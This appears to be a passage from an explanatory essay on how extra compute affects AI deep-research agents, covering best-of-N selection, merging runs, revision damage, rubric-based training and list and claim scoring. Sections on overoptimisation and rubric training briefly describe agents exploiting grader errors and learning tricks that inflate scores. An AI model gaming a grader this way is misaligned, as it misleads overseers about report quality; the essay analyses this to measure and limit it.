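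Generating 16 reports and keeping the one the grader scores highest takes 16 times as much compute as generating one, and raises quality by 3.5 points. Another 48 reports add only 1.2 points. The grader's score rises twice as much as quality, because selection favors reports the grader overrates as well as better ones. An operator therefore needs human readers or a different grader to measure the gain, and a second model that shares the first one's mistakes will still overstate it.

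If a grader's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with report quality, it scores the better of two reports higher about two thirds of the time. In general, the share is 1/2 + arcsin(correlation)/π, so an operator can estimate the correlation by testing the grader on pairs of reports.

In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with groups of two, three and four reports. The reports in a group answered the same request, had similar lengths and were fairly close in quality. The correct choice was the report with the highest score on its original benchmark, and human reviewers removed groups where they completely disagreed with those scores. The graders chose without seeing the benchmark's rubric.

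| Grader | Picks the best of 2 | Best of 3 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 91% | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81% | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 60% | 58% |
| Random choice | 50% | 33% | 25% |

GPT-4.1 was the best grader on pairs but much worse with three or four reports. There were only 33 groups of four, so small differences in the last column mean little.

These graders read the reports side by side. When they scored each report separately, accuracy fell by 25 to 28 points on average, and Qwen3's accuracy on pairs dropped from 81% to 52.5%. By the formula above, that drop means the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.08, which would reduce the gain with 16 reports from 5.9 points to 0.6. The true correlation was probably somewhat higher than 0.08, because many of the errors were ties. Without a rubric, the graders gave most reports 80 or 85.

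Changing the order of the reports in a side-by-side comparison moved accuracy by up to 7 points. The operator can compare each pair in both orders, but this doubles the number of comparisons.

Best-of-N is also a harder test for a grader than this one, because all the reports come from the same agent. Suppose a grader's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with quality across reports from different systems, and the quality of those reports has a standard deviation of 12 points. The grader's errors then have a standard deviation of 9 points. If the quality of one agent's reports has a standard deviation of only 4 points and the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.41. A grader that ranks different systems well may therefore be much worse at choosing among one agent's reports.

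### When more candidates make the choice worse

As long as the errors are normally distributed and the correlation is positive, writing more reports never lowers the expected quality of the chosen one. It can lower it if the grader occasionally scores a bad report far too high, because a larger batch is more likely to contain such a report.

Suppose one report in a hundred makes a confident false claim, such as a running time of 20 hours for a unit that runs for only 10. The claim makes the report 10 points worse than average, but the grader always gives it the highest score in the batch.

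| Reports written | Chance that the batch contains the false claim | Gain with normal errors only | Gain with the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | −0.1 points |
| 4 | 4% | 2.1 points | 1.6 points |
| 8 | 8% | 2.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 16 | 15% | 3.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 64 | 47% | 4.7 points | −2.3 points |

Here the best batch size is about eight. Using the grader to choose from 64 reports would give a worse result than writing one report without the grader. The grader's scores would keep rising as the batch grew, so the operator couldn't tell from them that the chosen report was getting worse.

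Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this reversal in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using much shorter chatbot answers. They replaced human judges with a large reward model, a model trained to score answers. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and used those as graders. As they optimised answers for a small grader's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

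For best-of-N, the large model's score was fitted with the formula d(α − βd). The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N. The constant α sets the initial gain, β sets how quickly the grader's errors erode it, and the score peaks at d = α/(2β). The gain eroded more slowly with larger graders and with graders trained on more verdicts.

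This distance grows slowly, from 1.35 with 16 candidates to 1.78 with 64 and 2.43 with 1,000. Best-of-N is therefore a fairly mild form of optimisation, and with a decent grader it may never reach the peak at any batch size within an operator's budget. But α and β depend on the grader and the task, so an operator can't use their values for chatbot answers to decide how many reports to write.

### Picking and merging in practice

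In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested picking and merging on both short answers and reports. Three open-weight models, GLM-4.7-Flash, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5, attempted each task eight times. The table gives averages over the three models for 150 BrowseComp questions and the 101 requests in *ResearchRubrics*.

| Method | BrowseComp | ResearchRubrics |
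|---|---|---|
| One run | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Pick the run with the highest self-reported confidence | 60.2% | 39.7% |
| Merge the eight final answers or reports | 61.8% | 41.0% |
| Merge summaries of the eight runs | 62.4% | 36.5% |
| Merge with an agent that can search the runs | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Best of the eight, according to the test's own grader | 66.4% | 50.2% |

Picking by confidence added 21 points on BrowseComp but less than half a point on reports. The models' confidence was a good predictor of whether a short answer was correct, but it had almost no correlation with report quality, so the selection formula predicts no gain for reports. Lee and colleagues call this method best-of-N, but no grader reads the reports, so the result isn't evidence against picking with a good grader.

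The last row shows how much picking could have improved the score. It appears to give the highest score among the eight reports, and it fits the selection formula assuming a perfect correlation and a spread of about 7.7 points. An ideal choice would have added 27 points on BrowseComp but only 11 on reports, because another BrowseComp run can turn a wrong answer into a right one, while another report usually meets many of the same criteria as the last.

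The most successful method used a merging agent, which reads all eight final reports, notes where they disagree, and searches the run logs by keyword for the evidence behind each version. It can't search the web. In the cold-chain example, it could take the maintenance section from one report and the correct running time from another, after finding the manufacturer's figure in the log.

With two, four and eight runs, this agent scored 43.0%, 45.1% and 46.7% on reports, and 49.0%, 56.4% and 63.3% on BrowseComp. Both scores started at 39.3%, so eight runs improved short answers by more than three times as much as reports, with the same models and merging method. The two scores are in different units, and the report runs used only about half as many tokens. But the agent also recovered a much larger share of the points it had initially lost on BrowseComp (40%) than on reports (12%).

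An operator picking one of eight reports would need a grader with a correlation of about 0.68 to match the merging agent's 7.4-point gain. When Lee and colleagues had the same agent pick a single report instead of writing a new one, it did much worse. They suggest that the strengths were spread across the drafts, so choosing one meant losing what the others did better.

Merging without access to the logs was less reliable. GLM-4.7-Flash's score fell slightly, from 37.5% to 36.8%, when it merged eight finished reports. When the stronger MiniMax model merged the same reports, the score rose to 43.1%. Merging from summaries lowered GLM's score by nearly 6 points, which Lee and colleagues attribute to lost detail and coherence. The same method worked well on BrowseComp, which supports the earlier concern that summaries harm reports more than short answers.

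The merging step is cheap. For Qwen3.5, one run on a ResearchRubrics request cost about 3 cents, and eight runs with merging cost 25 cents, including 3 cents for the merging. The score rose by 8.9 points.

On 100 difficult medical requests from HealthBench, the average score rose from 10.4% to 22.9% with two runs and 26.8% with eight. Three quarters of the gain came with the second run. Some of it may come from having a model rewrite the answer, or from longer answers, rather than from the additional research. The tests of the merging agent start at two runs, so they can't separate these effects.

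The merging agent had no access to the rubrics or scores, so its gains aren't inflated the way a score is when a grader rates the report it chose. But no people compared the merged reports with the originals, and a merged report may meet more criteria and still be harder to use.

An operator can also merge earlier, at the planning stage. In the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, three planners each search the web briefly and propose an outline with research questions for every section. Another model combines the three plans before the detailed research starts. On a subset of ResearchRubrics, using the combined plan instead of a single planner's plan raised the final report's score from 81.7 to 85.1. The score was 84.3 when the combined plan went through one round of criticism and revision and 84.9 after two rounds, even though the revised plans covered more of the rubric's criteria.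 Each report was graded only once, so these small drops could easily be noise.

Parallel agents can also divide a request among themselves. In *O-Researcher* (2026), agents research separate parts of a request and a final step combines their findings. With this method, GPT-5's score for comprehensiveness rose from 40.6 to 49.6 and its score for insight from 38.6 to 48.7. Because the agents produce a single report, the operator doesn't have to choose among several, but also can't find mistakes by comparing versions.

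### Fixing one part and breaking another

An operator who has a report revised still has to choose between the old draft and the new one, because the new one may be worse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* with five research agents from 2025, including systems from OpenAI and Perplexity. A model took a criterion that an agent's report had failed and phrased it as a request a user might make, and the agent then revised the report.

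The agents satisfied about 92% of these requests, but they also damaged 31% of the criteria that the report had already met at least partly. They damaged 21% when the requests concerned only formatting, and 13% when they were given a general instruction to reflect on the report and revise it.

Suppose a cold-chain report meets 24 criteria and the procurement lead asks for one more. A revision with a 92% chance of meeting it adds 0.92 criteria on average, so it breaks even if it loses about 4% of the existing 24 and nothing else changes. At a damage rate of 31%, it would harm about seven. The measured losses were smaller than this implies, partly because damaged criteria often dropped from full to partial credit. Still, on ResearchRubrics, every agent's coverage fell by 2.7 to 11.5 points after a request for missing content.

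Asking for several changes at once worked better than repeating single requests. The agents made the changes about as reliably and damaged less of the existing report. With repeated single requests, some agents improved gradually over four drafts, but Perplexity's agent went from meeting 90% of requests after its first revision to meeting only 66% of all requests made so far by the last draft. It had undone some of its own repairs, even with explicit instructions.

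Chen and colleagues then gave the revision to a separate model that was good at following instructions. This cut the damage rate for OpenAI's agent from 30% to 11%, and coverage rose by 5.1 points instead of falling by 3.7. But the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 30 points, compared with 22 when the agent revised its own report. An operator who selected revisions by coverage alone would choose the separate model and get worse citations.

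Two of the researchers checked 60 of the grader's verdicts on damaged criteria and agreed with about 96% of them, so the damage was probably real. The study mostly used smaller models, but OpenAI's stronger o3 agent also had a damage rate of 19% when tested on ten requests. Newer agents and systems designed around repeated drafting, like the one in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion*, may do better.

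LongCat's developers limited the damage by having one editor read the whole report and assign changes, while other editors rewrote only their own sections. The editors also received excerpts from the sources. The table shows scores after each round on small sets of requests. A grader scored readability by comparing each edited report with the original, and a score of 50 means no preference.

| | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | Readability |
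|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited draft | 55.9 | 85.9 | — |
| One round | 55.2 | 85.2 | 50.4 |
| Two rounds | 55.7 | 86.9 | 53.3 |
| Three rounds | 58.4 | 86.0 | 54.0 |

After three rounds, the gain was 2.5 points on DeepResearch Bench II (95% interval 0.6 to 4.8) and 0.1 points on ResearchRubrics (−0.8 to 1.2). The intervals don't account for the grader's inconsistency, and the developers enlarged the sets of requests after seeing early results, so the evidence for a gain is modest.

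The average readability score also combines an improvement on ResearchRubrics with a slight decline on DeepResearch Bench II, the benchmark where the rubric score rose.

Individual reports show why such gains are hard to interpret. In one, an editor corrected a table that listed the wrong country and number of participants for a study, and the score rose by 1.6 points. In another, on a metalworking process called hydroforming, most of the facts that earned new credit were already in the unedited draft, but the grader had missed them.

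An operator can protect against bad revisions by grading every draft and keeping the one with the highest grade, but this makes revision another form of best-of-N. *AgentCPM-Report* ended its training examples at the highest-graded draft, and some of those drafts will have ranked first because the grader overrated them.

### Training an agent against a rubric

Developers can use a grader's scores to train an agent as well as to choose among its reports. The agent writes several reports for each request, and training makes it more likely to write like the high-scoring ones. Over thousands of requests, training can change the reports far more than picking one of 64 does, so the agent can also exploit the grader's mistakes more.

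One defence is to base the rubrics on human judgment. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 16 experts compared pairs of reports on more than 5,000 requests, with at least three experts per pair. The researchers trained a model to write rubrics, rewarding it when a rubric gave the experts' preferred report the higher score. On pairs held back from training, these rubrics matched the experts' choices more often than general or unadapted ones.

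But the experts judged reports that existed before the agent was trained. As training changes the agent's writing, the rubrics are used to score reports unlike any the experts compared. The researchers had also removed reports with obvious factual errors, so the comparisons showed little about how heavily readers would penalise such errors. Model graders measured the trained agent's improvement, and the human comparisons validated only the rubrics.

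The system in *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides a topic into smaller questions, up to three levels deep, and keeps only those it can answer from documents it has found. It then writes the research request and the rubric together from this material. Every factual criterion has supporting documents, which reduces the risk of rewarding an agent for a claim that the rubric's author only assumed to be true.

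They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on about 9,000 requests, and it performed about as well as *DR Tulu* with roughly one thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning. The three benchmarks have their own scoring methods, so the result doesn't depend only on the grader used in training, but it isn't evidence that human readers prefer the reports. These rubrics, like other fixed ones, also can't reward an unexpected finding, such as the closed workshop in Abidjan.

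*DR Tulu* updates its rubrics during training. A model compares the agent's latest reports on a request and adds criteria that distinguish good reports from bad ones, including criteria that penalise tricks the agent has recently learned. If one report mentions the closed workshop, the model can add a criterion that rewards later reports for finding it too, but it must first identify that detail as true and important.

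Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, argue that a fixed grader stops providing useful feedback once the agent has learned to satisfy it. They train one model to both write and grade reports, so that its standards can rise with its ability. The model earns rewards for writing reports that score well and for choosing grading criteria that lead repeated reports on the same request to similar conclusions.

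They caution that this agreement measures stability, not correctness. If eight cold-chain reports all recommend the unit with the false 20-hour running time, the grader still receives its full reward for agreement. The system has to catch the error by checking evidence and filtering out invalid scores.

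## Breaking a report into answers that can be checked

A reader can look up most of the claims in a cold-chain report, such as how long a unit runs without power or who repairs it in Dakar, though not whether the report as a whole is right. If more compute helps an agent find and check single facts, it should also help with a report built from them. This is the best reason to expect more compute to improve reports as well as short answers, though it applies to some parts of a report more than others.

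### The argument for carry-over

The argument has four steps:

1. A report rests on many factual findings.
2. An agent can search for each finding and check it, as it would a short answer.
3. With more compute, the agent finds more of them and gets fewer wrong.
4. The report therefore improves.

The improvement from extra checking could be large, because a recommendation often needs several findings to be right at once. Suppose the choice of a refrigeration unit depends on ten findings, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right. All ten will be right about 60% of the time. If extra checking raises each chance to 99%, that figure rises to about 90%.

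*Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates finding the claims that answer a request from writing a report based on them. It defines deep research by broad and demanding exploration, and treats the writing as a problem that can be studied separately.

The argument covers a report only to the extent that the report's value lies in facts. In DRACO, about half the criteria concern specific facts, and the rest concern analysis, presentation and citations. Even for the factual criteria, an agent has to think of a question before it can search for the answer.

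### Knowing what to ask

A BrowseComp question states exactly what the agent must find. The cold-chain request includes some of the necessary questions, such as who maintains each unit in Lagos, but leaves out others, such as what import duties apply and whether the workshop in Abidjan is still open.

Java and colleagues measured this problem in work presented at a 2026 conference. They worked out the smallest set of searches needed to find the information each request called for, then counted how many of those searches each of four agents made. OpenAI's agent covered 66.0% of them, the open-source DeepResearcher 53.4%, Perplexity's agent 52.0% and Google's 46.8%.

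The researchers report that broader exploration was associated with higher scores, and OpenAI's agent made the most independent queries (64) and had the best coverage. But more searches didn't guarantee better coverage. Google's agent averaged 24 independent queries and DeepResearcher only 5, yet DeepResearcher covered more of the necessary ones. The agents use different models, so the comparison can't show how a larger budget would affect any one agent.

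The share of necessary findings that an agent obtains is roughly the share it asks about times the share of those it finds. If it asks about 66% and finds 70% of those, it obtains 46%. Raising the success rate of its searches to 95% brings this to 63%. Keeping the success rate at 70% but asking about 90% of the necessary findings also brings it to 63%. An agent that never broadens its questions can't get past 66%, however much compute it uses to answer them.

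More compute can also help an agent find new questions. A page about import duties may raise a question about exemptions for medical equipment, and the agent in *FS-Researcher* reviews its notes for gaps before each new round. Missing questions therefore limit the gains most when an agent uses the extra compute to repeat or recheck searches it has already planned.

### Lists with no clear end

Requests for complete lists fall between short answers and reports. A grader can check every item, but the agent has to decide when it has found them all. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 tasks in 17 fields, some with a single answer and the others with a set of answers. One task asks for every country with between one and two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023.

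The main score, F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of submitted items that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that the agent submitted. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This average is closer to the lower of the two figures, so an agent can't make up for a poor list by doing well on only one measure. The benchmark also sorts responses into four categories. Suppose the task is to list every off-grid refrigeration unit on sale in Ghana that runs for at least 12 hours without power, and ten units qualify.

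| When the agent stops | Correct items | Wrong items | Precision | Recall | F1 | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too early | 6 | 0 | 100% | 60% | 75% | Partially correct |
| At the right time | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Fully correct |
| Too late | 10 | 4 | 71% | 100% | 83% | Correct with extraneous answers |

The remaining category, fully incorrect, is for responses without a single correct item.

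Ending an early search too soon can limit recall for the whole task. An agent might first list the suppliers, then their products, and then check each running time. If it stops after 12 of 20 suppliers, and the suitable units are spread evenly among them, it will miss 40% of those units. A verifier that checks every item on the finished list won't detect the missing ones. It can raise precision by removing bad items, but it can't raise recall without searching for items that aren't on the list.

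Gupta and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5 Pro stopped too early. It found a spreadsheet that apparently contained all the airport data it needed, but stopped when it couldn't open the file. Google's research agent encountered the same data, continued with other sources and got part of the answer.

Google's agent had the highest F1, 81.9%, but only 66.1% of its responses were fully correct. GPT-5 Pro was fully correct almost as often (65.2%), but its F1 was lower, at 79.0%, partly because more of its responses contained no correct answers (14.1% versus 10.0%).

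On these tasks, the share of fully correct responses from Google's agent rose from 67.2% with one sample per task to 74.5% with two, 81.7% with four and 85.7% with eight. Each doubling of the number of samples removed between 22% and 28% of the remaining failures. If a task counts as solved when any sample is fully correct, these figures measure coverage, and an operator would still have to pick the right list.

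An operator can also combine lists item by item, which isn't possible with whole reports. In the next table, each of eight runs has a 70% chance of finding each of ten correct items and a 10% chance of including each of ten plausible wrong ones. The chances are independent, and the results are approximate averages.

| Method | Correct items | Wrong items | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 7.0 | 1.0 | 78% |
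| Keep every item from all eight runs | 10.0 | 5.7 | 78% |
| Keep items that at least four runs found | 9.4 | 0.1 | 97% |

Merging the items from all runs doesn't improve F1, because the extra wrong items cancel the benefit of a complete list. Voting on each item works much better, though it would work less well for an obscure unit that most runs miss or a mistake that most runs share.

### Lists and reports in Anthropic's tests

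Anthropic tested its models on DeepSearchQA at max effort with a limit of 1M tokens. It published the results for Opus 4.8 and earlier models in May 2026 and added Mythos 5 in June. The "items missing" column below is the remainder after the three categories Anthropic reports, and corresponds to partially correct responses.

| Model | F1 | Fully correct | Items missing | Complete, with extra items | Fully incorrect |
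|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.7% | 77.3% | 10.2% | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.4% | 79.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | 84.8% | 7.0% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94.4% | 86.9% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 94.2% | 87.0% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.2% |

Even Mythos 5 left out correct items more often than it submitted a complete list with extras. Its incomplete or overlong lists were still fairly good, with an average F1 of about 73%, since they made up 9.8% of responses and contributed 7.2 points to the overall F1.

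Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 here, although it had scored lower on BrowseComp in April. This lead is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that Opus 4.7 was worse at finding facts within 1M tokens. This fits the explanation that any weakness it had was in much longer runs.

Anthropic also varied effort from low to max and plotted the scores against cost. For Opus 5, it used the same token limit as on DRACO and listed exact scores only for max effort, so it gives no figures for the gain from each increase in effort.

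None of these curves extends beyond 1M tokens. In the May results, older models scored slightly lower than in Anthropic's previous publications, which the company attributes to using a 1M budget without context compaction. Longer runs or compaction may therefore help a little with complete lists, but Anthropic found that compaction didn't significantly help on DRACO.

From Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, F1 on lists rose by 1.1 points, which is within the margin of error, while the DRACO score for reports rose by 6.0. List scores were already closer to their maximum, but reports also gained more as a share of the missing points, about 31% compared with 16% for lists. Mythos 5 probably wrote better reports for reasons other than more complete searching, such as better analysis or closer attention to the request. Anthropic dropped DeepSearchQA from the search benchmarks in its September tests of Fable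 5.1.

### Scoring the claims in a report

Precision and recall can also be used to score a report's claims if we know which claims it should contain. Java and colleagues ensured this for their benchmark, LiveDRBench, by working backwards. They often started from a document with known facts, such as a paper on a material, and turned them into a request to identify the material and the paper. The benchmark has 100 tasks, including requests for datasets, flight incidents and earlier research on an idea.

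Each claim can have subclaims, such as the source that supports it. A claim contributes its own score, usually 0 or 1, times the average score of its subclaims. It contributes nothing if it is wrong or if all its subclaims are wrong. Suppose a report makes three claims about refrigeration units. One is fully right, one is right but has one wrong subclaim out of two, and one is wrong. They contribute 1, 0.5 and 0, so precision is 1.5/3, or 50%. If the answer key has five claims, recall is 1.5/5, or 30%.

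Scores fall sharply when an agent must give the right evidence as well as the right answer. On the materials tasks, OpenAI's agent had an F1 of 0.735 for naming the right paper and 0.504 for naming the right material, but only 0.314 for getting both right together. A report can therefore contain many correct facts without linking them to the right sources.

On tasks that asked for complete lists of films, books or similar items, the same agent had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.53. Perplexity's and Google's agents also had lower recall than precision. These systems are from 2025, and the newer Claude models do far better on DeepSearchQA, though its tasks are different.

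Java and colleagues also had people check every claim the agents made and add any correct ones to the answer key. This would give credit for an unexpected finding that a fixed rubric would ignore, such as the closed workshop in Abidjan. But someone has to repeat this check whenever a new agent finds something else. The formula can also give important claims more weight, but the designer has to choose the weights.

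Other benchmarks treat the sources in a report as the items to find. *ReportBench* (2025) compares an agent's references with those in an expert survey on the same subject. OpenAI's reports had about 10 references on average, with 38.5% precision and 3.3% recall. Google's had about 32, with 14.5% precision and 3.6% recall, so they had three times as many references but few additional relevant ones. Recall this low isn't necessarily a fault, since a useful report can cite far fewer papers than an academic survey.

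*TaxoBench* (2026) tests whether agents can also organise what they find. The best agent found only 20.9% of the papers that experts had cited. In a second test that worded the topics differently, three newer agents reached up to 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

The results offer some support for carry-over. Across seven agents, those that found the right papers more accurately also tended to organise them more like the experts (rank correlation 0.89), though a stronger model may simply be better at both. One agent's grouping scored 4% for agreement with the experts, where 0% is the level expected by chance and 100% is a perfect match. When *TaxoBench* counted only the expert papers that the agent had found, the score rose to 40%. Missing papers explain much of the gap, but the agent still grouped the papers it found quite differently from the experts.

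Claim scores don't measure how a report uses its claims. Two cold-chain reports with the same 30 correct claims would get the same precision and recall even if they recommended different units.

### Conflicting findings and matters of judgment

An agent with a larger budget may find a second source that seems to disagree with the first. Suppose a manufacturer's brochure gives a unit's running time as 20 hours and a laboratory's test report gives 10. Both could be right if the manufacturer tested the unit at 25°C with its doors shut, and the laboratory tested it at 38°C and opened the doors every hour.

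*CompareDR* (2026) instructs its grader to mark a claim as supported, partially supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient material, and not to treat results from different operating conditions as a contradiction. The grader might therefore mark "20 hours" as partially supported, because the brochure confirms the number only for cool weather.

More research can resolve such a conflict by finding the test conditions. It can also reveal conflicts that a shorter run would have missed, which makes the report less definite but more accurate. Comparing findings can become more work faster than checking them individually does. Fifteen findings form 105 pairs, and thirty form 435. Most pairs contain unrelated findings, but the agent has to notice the related ones.

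Suppose the agent has established every relevant fact. Unit A runs for 16 hours, and Unit B runs for 30 but costs $600 more per journey. The agent still can't look up which unit the procurement lead should buy on any web page.

Research can still turn part of this judgment into a factual question. If 2% of journeys last between 16 and 30 hours and a spoiled shipment costs $50,000, Unit A's expected loss is $1,000 per journey, and Unit B is the better buy. If only 1% of journeys take that long, the expected loss is $500, and Unit A is cheaper overall. Better data on travel times could therefore change the recommendation, and might be more useful than many more facts about competing products.

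But the lead may care about more than the average cost. A spoiled shipment could leave children without vaccines for months, and the lead might pay extra to avoid that even when the calculation favours Unit A. The agent can explain the choice and ask the lead what matters most, but it won't learn from a longer search how the lead weighs money against that risk.

Choosing what to include raises a similar problem. DeepSearchQA gives every correct item on a list equal weight, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that future versions could distinguish core items from peripheral ones. An agent writing a report always has to make that distinction. If it has 60 verified facts and room for 20, it has to decide which ones the reader needs.

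### Six more facts from three times the budget

Suppose an agent writes the cold-chain report twice, first using 300,000 tokens and then 900,000. An expert has listed 30 relevant facts. The first report contains 18 of them and two false claims. The second contains those 18 facts, six more from the list, and the same two false claims. Both recommend the same unit for the same reasons, and neither weighs the price against the risk of a spoiled shipment.

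For the DRACO score, suppose the positive criteria are worth 200 points and the first report earns 130. Four of the six new facts match criteria worth 5 points each. For RACE, the weights and the reference report's mark of 7.65 come from the earlier cold-chain example. The mark for comprehensiveness rises from 5 to 7, while the marks for insight, instruction following and readability stay at 6, 7 and 8.

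| Measure | First report | Second report | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of claims | 90% | 92% | +2 points |
| Recall of claims | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| F1 of claims | 72% | 86% | +14 points |
| DRACO score | 65% | 75% | +10 points |
| RACE score | 44.8% | 47.1% | +2.3 points |
| RACE mark for insight | 6 | 6 | None |

Recall shows the improvement most clearly because it directly measures what changed. The DRACO gain depends on which facts the rubric's author listed, and it would be zero if none of the six new facts matched a criterion. FACT's count of effective citations would rise by six if the agent cited a supporting page for each new fact.

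A direct comparison might also favour the second report. In DeepConsult, as *FS-Researcher* describes it, a grader compares each report with a baseline on instruction following, comprehensiveness, completeness and writing quality. Two of these concern coverage, and none specifically concerns the strength of the argument. The second report could therefore beat a baseline that the first lost to, even if its argument were no stronger. If the first report had already won, the result would stay the same.

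To measure the argument separately, an evaluator could ask experts whether the recommendation follows from the evidence, or add a criterion that requires the report to weigh price against the risk of spoilage. Neither measure should change in this example. The evaluator could also give the same writer the findings from both runs to see whether the extra facts allow a better argument.

How much the extra research helps the procurement lead depends on which six facts the agent found. If one of them is that nobody in Abidjan repairs the recommended unit, the lead can reject it even though that conclusion isn't in the report. If all six are prices for units the lead has already ruled out, recall still rises by 20 points, but the research hasn't helped with the purchase.
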